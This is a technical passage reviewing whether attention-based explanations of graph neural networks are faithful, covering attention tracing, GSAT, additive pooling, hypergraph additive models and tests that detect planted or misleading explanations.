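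This is good evidence that attention ranked the regions usefully in this network, but weaker evidence that the regions mattered because of the attention they received. The final classifier receives both the region vectors and the GAT's output, so setting a region's vector to zero removes its contribution to both. A region could therefore matter mainly through its direct input to the classifier and also happen to receive high attention. Masking only the attention weights, as Shin and colleagues did, would test the GAT's contribution separately.

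A random order is also an easy baseline to beat. In Serrano and Smith's experiments, attention weights beat random erasure too, but gradients usually did better. Comparing attention with gradients, or with the size of each region, would show whether it improves on simpler rankings.

The result depended on the task. When Behrad and colleagues trained the network to predict an overall composition score for paintings, attention was nearly uniform across the regions, so there was hardly any ranking of regions to test. The same happened when they trained a large image model together with the GAT, which then relied mostly on the image model's features.

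### Carrying the flows through the readout

GATT explains the prediction for one target node, but a prediction about a whole graph uses all the nodes. If the readout is a sum, it is natural to add up each edge's scores over all target nodes.

Attention pooling requires one more factor. The calculation below extends GATT to this case and is not part of the method itself. The pooled vector is Σᵥ αᵥhᵥ, which amounts to placing a new root above the computation trees of all the nodes and connecting it to each node v with the weight αᵥ. Every flow that ends at node v is then multiplied by αᵥ. The share of the pooled vector that started at node j is

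rⱼ = Σᵥ αᵥ [A_L ⋯ A₁]ᵥⱼ

and the score of an edge is Σᵥ αᵥΦᵥ(j → k). For the one-layer ethanol network at the start of this section, the shares are as follows.

| Atom | Readout weight | Traced share rⱼ | Traced share with equal weights throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| End carbon | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Middle carbon | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Oxygen | 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.28 |

Tracing moves most of the credit from the middle carbon to the oxygen, which had the decisive feature. Multiplying each atom's share by the class score of its original features gives 0, 0 and 0.62, which add up to the output. This step is exact only because the example has no nonlinear functions.

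The same calculation works for graph layers that average over neighbours without attention, because the fixed averaging weights can serve as the matrix entries. It does not cover the gated recurrent units in Nikolentzos and colleagues' word graph network, or the document node that bypasses the network's readout.

A masking test of this extension would have to account for the readout weights, which depend on the hidden vectors. If the readout weights stay fixed, masking the oxygen's edge to the middle carbon lowers the output from 0.62 to 0.06. But masking also changes the middle carbon's vector, so its raw score may change too. If its readout weight fell to 0.2 and the other two atoms received 0.4 each, the output would be 0.24. The edge's effect would then be 0.38 instead of the 0.56 that matches its traced score of 0.8 × 0.7.

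The last column of the table gives a baseline for any such test. The middle carbon has the largest share even when all weights are equal, so tracing is biased towards well-connected atoms, as is dividing edge scores between atoms.

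## Graph models built so that their attention explains them

Tracing and masking examine a network's weights after training. Designers can instead build the link between weights and predictions into the network. One approach limits how much of the graph can reach the predictor. Another makes the output a sum with one term for each part of the input. Networks that produce an explanation with each prediction are often called self-explainable, but several studies have found that their explanations can be unfaithful too.

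### Keeping each edge with a learned probability

*Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) proposed Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT). GSAT assigns weights to edges and doesn't use a softmax to make them sum to 1. A graph network computes a hidden vector for each node, and a small network turns the vectors of the two nodes joined by edge e into a probability pₑ. During training, GSAT keeps the edge with probability pₑ and otherwise drops it. The same graph network, with a different last layer, then predicts the label using the edges that remain.

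For one graph, training minimises

prediction error + β Σₑ [pₑ log(pₑ/r) + (1 − pₑ) log((1 − pₑ)/(1 − r))]

The prior r is a fixed probability, 0.7 in most of the experiments, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The term in brackets is zero when pₑ equals r and grows as pₑ moves away from r in either direction. With r at 0.7, the term is 0.36 for an edge GSAT always keeps and 1.20 for an edge it always drops.

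The penalty therefore doesn't favour small explanations. Miao and colleagues didn't want to assume how large an explanation should be, because the groups of atoms that matter can differ greatly in size. Those that make a molecule less soluble, for example, range from a single chlorine atom to a group with ten carbons.

### Why unneeded edges drift to the prior

Training separates the edges as follows:

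1. In each pass, GSAT drops some edges at random.
2. If a dropped edge belongs to a pattern that the predictor needs, the prediction error tends to rise. Training responds by raising that edge's probability towards 1.
3. If the predictor doesn't need the edge, dropping it makes no difference to the error. Only the penalty then acts on pₑ, and it moves pₑ to r.
4. After training, a user ranks the edges by pₑ and takes the highest as the explanation.

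The balance between the two forces has a simple form if losing an edge adds a fixed amount g to the prediction error. Training then settles where

log(pₑ/(1 − pₑ)) = log(r/(1 − r)) + g/β

When r is 0.7, an edge with g = 0 ends at 0.70 and an edge with g = 3β ends at 0.98. A misleading edge whose removal lowers the error by β ends at 0.46.

Redundant edges get lower probabilities. Suppose either of two edges is enough for a correct prediction, and losing both adds 3β to the error. Each edge then gets a probability of about 0.81, because the other often makes up for its absence.

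Readers have to compare these probabilities with the prior. A value of 0.7 here means that the edge made no difference, even though the number looks high. The same caution applies to a design by Magister and Liò, which mixes attention weights with fixed weights based on the graph's structure. A trained number γ sets the share that comes from attention. Because a penalty pulls γ towards 0.8, a value near 0.8 may reflect the designers' target more than the data.

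### GSAT's accuracy and explanation scores

Miao and colleagues compared GSAT's edge rankings with known answers, using the same AUC as in the counting tasks. Each artificial graph in BA-2Motifs contains either a house-shaped pattern or a five-node ring. Mutag contains molecules, and the correct answers are two groups of atoms associated with mutagenicity. In Spurious-Motif, the class depends on an attached pattern, but the rest of the graph also matches the class in a share b of the training graphs. The test graphs don't have this link.

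| Dataset | Best earlier method | GSAT | GSAT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 92.5 | 98.7 | 97.4 |
| Mutag | 91.0 | 99.6 | 97.8 |
| Digits (MNIST) | 73.1 | 83.4 | 83.7 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.5 | 78.2 | 78.5 | 85.6 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.7 | 77.7 | 74.1 | 85.6 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.9 | 72.3 | 72.0 | 83.6 |

The version in the last column starts from a network that the team had already trained without GSAT. On Spurious-Motif, only this version clearly beat the earlier methods.

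GSAT also improved predictions on Spurious-Motif. The underlying network classified 39.9% of test graphs correctly at b = 0.5 and 38.6% at b = 0.9, and GSAT raised these to 52.7% and 44.2%. The fine-tuned version had better explanation scores but gained less accuracy, reaching 46.6% and 39.7%. On digits, review sentences and molecules tested against HIV, GSAT changed the prediction score by at most half a point.

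Randomly sampling edges was important for accurate explanations. Using pₑ as an ordinary weight instead lowered the explanation AUC at b = 0.5 from 79.8 to 59.6. Keeping the sampling but removing the penalty lowered it to 66.0. The drops were much smaller with a more expressive network, from 83.3 to 79.7 without sampling and to 82.0 without the penalty.

Miao and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, selecting the pattern that determines the label optimizes the ideal objective behind GSAT. One condition is that the label also determines the pattern, apart from noise. This condition is unrealistic for a property such as toxicity, where different structures can lead to the same label.

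### Applying the classifier before the sum

Additive pooling makes a different change. Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022), in *Additive MIL*, developed it for microscope slides, where the parts are image patches rather than nodes. MIL stands for multiple instance learning, the setting in which Ilse and colleagues introduced gated attention. If f is the classifier, the two forms are

ordinary attention pooling: output = f(Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ)

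additive pooling: output = Σᵢ f(αᵢhᵢ)

The additive version applies the classifier to each weighted vector separately and then adds the results. Each result is one patch's contribution to the output and can be positive or negative. With several classes, each patch has a separate contribution for each class, whereas its attention weight is the same for all classes.

If f is linear and has no constant, the two forms are identical, and each term is the product of attention weight and class score described earlier. The forms differ when f is nonlinear. In the three-node example, a classifier that multiplies the two coordinates gives 0.79 with ordinary pooling. With additive pooling, the nodes contribute 0, 0 and 0.27, so the output is 0.27. Because the additive model applies f to each node separately, it cannot combine node 1's first coordinate with node 2's second.

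This loss of flexibility did not consistently reduce accuracy. The table shows the percentage of slides classified correctly, first with ordinary pooling, then with additive pooling. The tasks are detecting breast cancer that has spread and identifying subtypes of lung and kidney cancer.

| Pooling method | Breast | Lung | Kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 75.1 → 73.4 | 83.0 → 86.6 | 91.8 → 90.2 |
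| Attention | 77.3 → 83.0 | 88.3 → 88.6 | 87.8 → 91.5 |
| Transformer | 80.5 → 80.5 | 87.8 → 89.5 | 91.5 → 91.1 |

The largest gain, on breast cancer, amounts to about seven of 129 test slides, and Javed and colleagues give no error bars.

They also compared two heat maps from the same additive model, one of contributions and one of attention weights, with cancer regions marked by a pathologist. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.42 for the contributions and 0.36 for the attention weights. On a healthy slide that the model had classified as cancerous, the contributions pointed to germinal centres, which are normal structures in lymph nodes, as a possible cause of the error, but the attention map did not.

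### What an exact contribution leaves out

Javed and colleagues prove that the terms are proportional to Shapley values. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the output from adding that part, over all possible orders of adding the parts one at a time. When the output is a sum with one term per part, this equals the part's own term, as long as the term doesn't depend on which other parts are present.

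Softmax weights do not meet that condition if the network recalculates them after a part is removed, so the part's term can still differ from the effect of removing it, as it did for node 3 in the three-node example.

The terms also belong to hidden vectors, which already mix features from several nodes after a graph layer. The transformer version for slides has the same problem because patches exchange information before pooling. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) adds the practical objection that a heat map shows where the important regions are but gives users little insight into what makes them important.

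### Additive terms on hypergraphs

*Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that avoids mixing the features. It works on hypergraphs, in which one edge can join any number of nodes. In a metabolic network, for example, an edge can represent a reaction and join all the molecules that take part in it.

To classify node i, the model gives each neighbour j an attention weight aᵢⱼ and passes each feature k through its own small network fₖ. Leaving out a further sum over different definitions of a neighbour, the score is

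zᵢ = Σⱼ Σₖ aᵢⱼ wₖ fₖ(xⱼₖ)

Here xⱼₖ is neighbour j's value for feature k, and wₖ is a trained weight for that feature. Each neighbour-feature pair has its own term. The model had the best average rank among 11 methods on six datasets, although it was not the most accurate on every dataset.

The team then removed neighbours, rescaled the remaining weights and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell. NTU2012 contains three-dimensional objects, and Pokec comes from a social network.

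| Dataset and number removed | Largest weights | Random | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTU2012, 1 neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.0004 | 12.2 |
| NTU2012, 10 neighbours | 0.0387 | 0.0128 | 3.0 |
| Pokec, 1 neighbour | 0.0014 | 0.0008 | 1.8 |
| Pokec, 10 neighbours | 0.0016 | 0.0015 | 1.1 |

On NTU2012, removing the neighbour with the largest weight had 12.2 times the effect of removing a random one. But the drop was only about half a percentage point, because the predictions depend mainly on node features that remain available when any one neighbour is removed. On Pokec, 79% of nodes have no neighbours at all, which helps explain why the effect was weaker there.

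Random removal is also an easy baseline to beat. The model pushes most neighbour weights to zero, and for one object only 7 of the 52 neighbourhood nodes had any weight. If those seven mattered equally, removing one of them would have about 7.4 times the average effect of a random removal. Much of the 12.2 ratio therefore comes from the difference between neighbours with some weight and neighbours with none. Comparing removals among only the seven would test the ranking more strictly.

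A second version of the model predicts missing reactions in metabolic networks. Its structural weights depend only on the distance between reactions, so removing one term leaves the others unchanged. On two networks, removing the ten largest terms contributed by other reactions lowered the AUC by 4.7 and 5.0 points, while removing ten random ones changed it by at most 0.02. On the other two, removing the ten largest lowered it by only 0.5 and 0.6 points.

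### Comparing built-in explanations with random ones

Self-explainable graph networks usually have an extractor, which scores nodes or edges, and a classifier, which predicts from the selected part. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) compared the selected parts with random subgraphs of the same size. One of the models they tested, GISST, uses attention with a penalty that favours small explanations. They did not test GSAT, which also uses attention.

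The table shows two measures for GISST. The first is how much the predicted probabilities change when only the explanation remains, where 0 means no change and larger changes score closer to 1. The second is the share of graphs for which removing the explanation changes whether the prediction is correct. A faithful explanation should score low on the first measure and high on the second.

| Dataset | Only explanation kept | Only random part kept | Explanation removed | Random part removed |
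|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood–brain barrier | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Mutag | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| BA-MultiShapes | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

GISST's explanations were clearly better than random ones at preserving the prediction on BA-2Motifs, but worse on the molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier. Several of these results varied widely across the five runs, so the smaller differences mean little.

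The result was more extreme for a model based on learned prototypes, which classified every BA-2Motifs graph correctly. Removing the subgraphs it gave as explanations affected only 1% of its answers, while removing random subgraphs affected 50%. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that such explanations may be faithful to the prototypes but lose accuracy when the model translates them into nodes and edges.

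*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that an explanation can be highly faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another.

### One weighted graph or many sampled graphs

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, identify a problem in how attention-based designs use their edge probabilities. In principle, the model should sample many subgraphs, make a prediction from each and average the predictions. Existing designs instead give the classifier one "soft" graph, with each edge weighted by its probability. The two procedures agree in general only if the classifier is linear in the edge weights.

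Even a network without nonlinear functions fails this condition if it has more than one layer. Suppose a message crosses an edge in the first layer and returns across it in the second. If the edge has probability 0.5, the soft graph multiplies the message by 0.5 twice, leaving 0.25. In sampled graphs, the edge is present half the time, and the message then returns at full strength, so the average is 0.5.

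The team measured this by replacing the learned attention with random values of similar mean and spread, which should change the predictions if they depend on the selected subgraph. On BA-2Motifs and Mutag, GSAT's predictions changed only one-third to one-half as much as those of a version that averaged over 10 or 100 sampled subgraphs. In Jain and Wallace's similar experiment on text, shuffling the attention weights often left the output almost unchanged.

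Chen and colleagues' remedy, the Graph Multilinear Network (GMT), trains the extractor by averaging predictions over sampled subgraphs. A new classifier then learns to predict from the extractor's output without sampling. Across 12 benchmarks, GMT improved both explanation scores and predictions by up to 10%. Greater sensitivity to the attention values shows that the classifier uses them, but not that the highlighted nodes contain the evidence for the label.

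### How an irrelevant node can carry the label

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, show how a network can use its explanation as a code. Their example is a set of graphs made of red and blue nodes, where a graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which have nothing to do with the label. A self-explainable network can solve the task as follows:

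1. The extractor, which sees the whole graph, compares the numbers of red and blue nodes.
2. If there are more blue nodes, it selects the violet node. Otherwise it selects the green one.
3. The classifier answers "positive" when it receives the violet node and "negative" when it receives the green one.

The network classifies every graph correctly, and the classifier does depend on the selected node. But a user would conclude that violet nodes make a graph positive, even though every graph contains one. The extractor makes the decision, and the explanation shows only the result.

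Azzolin and colleagues prove that this kind of solution is optimal for five designs, including GSAT and a version of GMT. Limiting information does not prevent it and can even favour the code, because the choice between green and violet carries at most one bit, while the red and blue nodes carry much more. Miao and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because it establishes only that the true pattern is optimal under its assumptions, and other choices could be optimal too.

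*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* reaches the related conclusion that popular designs implicitly search for the smallest subgraph that makes the classifier give the target prediction. In the colour example, a single violet node is such a subgraph.

Additive pooling is also vulnerable if the weights can depend on the rest of the graph. Suppose violet nodes have a class score of 1, green nodes −1, and red and blue nodes 0, and that the red and blue nodes determine whether all the attention goes to the violet node or the green node. The output is 1 if it goes to the violet node and −1 if it goes to the green node. The contributions add up exactly to the output, but the red and blue nodes are counted as contributing 0 even though they determined it.

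### Planting false explanations and detecting them

To show that networks can learn such codes, Azzolin and colleagues trained models to predict correctly while highlighting parts chosen in advance, such as background pixels in images of handwritten digits or punctuation in film reviews. On four datasets, GSAT trained this way lost at most 1.4 points of accuracy. The nodes it highlighted matched the chosen ones with F1 scores of 94% to 100%.

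The team advises switching off a model's other penalties during this training, so the experiment does not show that normal GSAT training would produce the same explanations. However, they report that meaningless explanations can also arise without manipulation, possibly because a code can improve accuracy. DIR, a model that must select a fixed share of the nodes, classified 42% of digits correctly after normal training and 95% after the manipulation.

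An attacker can also plant explanations that look right while the network relies on something else, such as a protected characteristic. So a close match with the expected answer, like GSAT's AUC of 99.6 on Mutag, does not prove that an explanation is faithful.

The manipulated models' explanations were known to be false, so they could be used to test faithfulness measures. The table gives the percentage of GSAT's false explanations that each measure rejected. EST, the team's new measure, combines different ways of changing the rest of the graph and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

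| Test | Colours | Digits | Mutag | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the rest of the graph | 12 | 65 | 21 | 51 |
| Delete the explanation | 15 | 38 | 5 | 19 |
| Replace the rest with part of another graph | 3 | 99 | 99 | 7 |
| Delete random edges from the rest | 11 | 99 | 70 | 14 |
| EST | 49 | 100 | 94 | 62 |

No older test in the table worked on all four datasets. For instance, deleting random edges is a poor test for the colour task because the label depends on the number of nodes, not their connections. EST was more reliable overall but still missed about half of the false explanations for colours and more than a third of those for reviews.

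### Remedies and their limits

Another check is to train several copies of a model and compare their explanations. In the colour task, a second network could use green for positive graphs and violet for negative ones and be equally accurate, so disagreement between copies would be a warning sign. Copies that happened to learn the same code would still pass. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that explanations often differ between random seeds. They trace this to redundant parts that weak limits on explanation size fail to remove, and propose combining several models to reduce the problem.

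*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proposes adding a second, readable predictor that ignores the edges. The combined model can use either predictor or both, depending on the task. Counting red and blue nodes would suit the readable predictor, so there would be less need to express the answer as a subgraph.

A stricter remedy is to keep each part's term from depending on another part's features. Feng and colleagues' model for metabolic reactions comes close, because each term uses only one reaction's features and its distance from the reaction in question. Their less strict model for classifying nodes computes the neighbour weights from the nodes' vectors, so a neighbour's term can depend on features other than its own.
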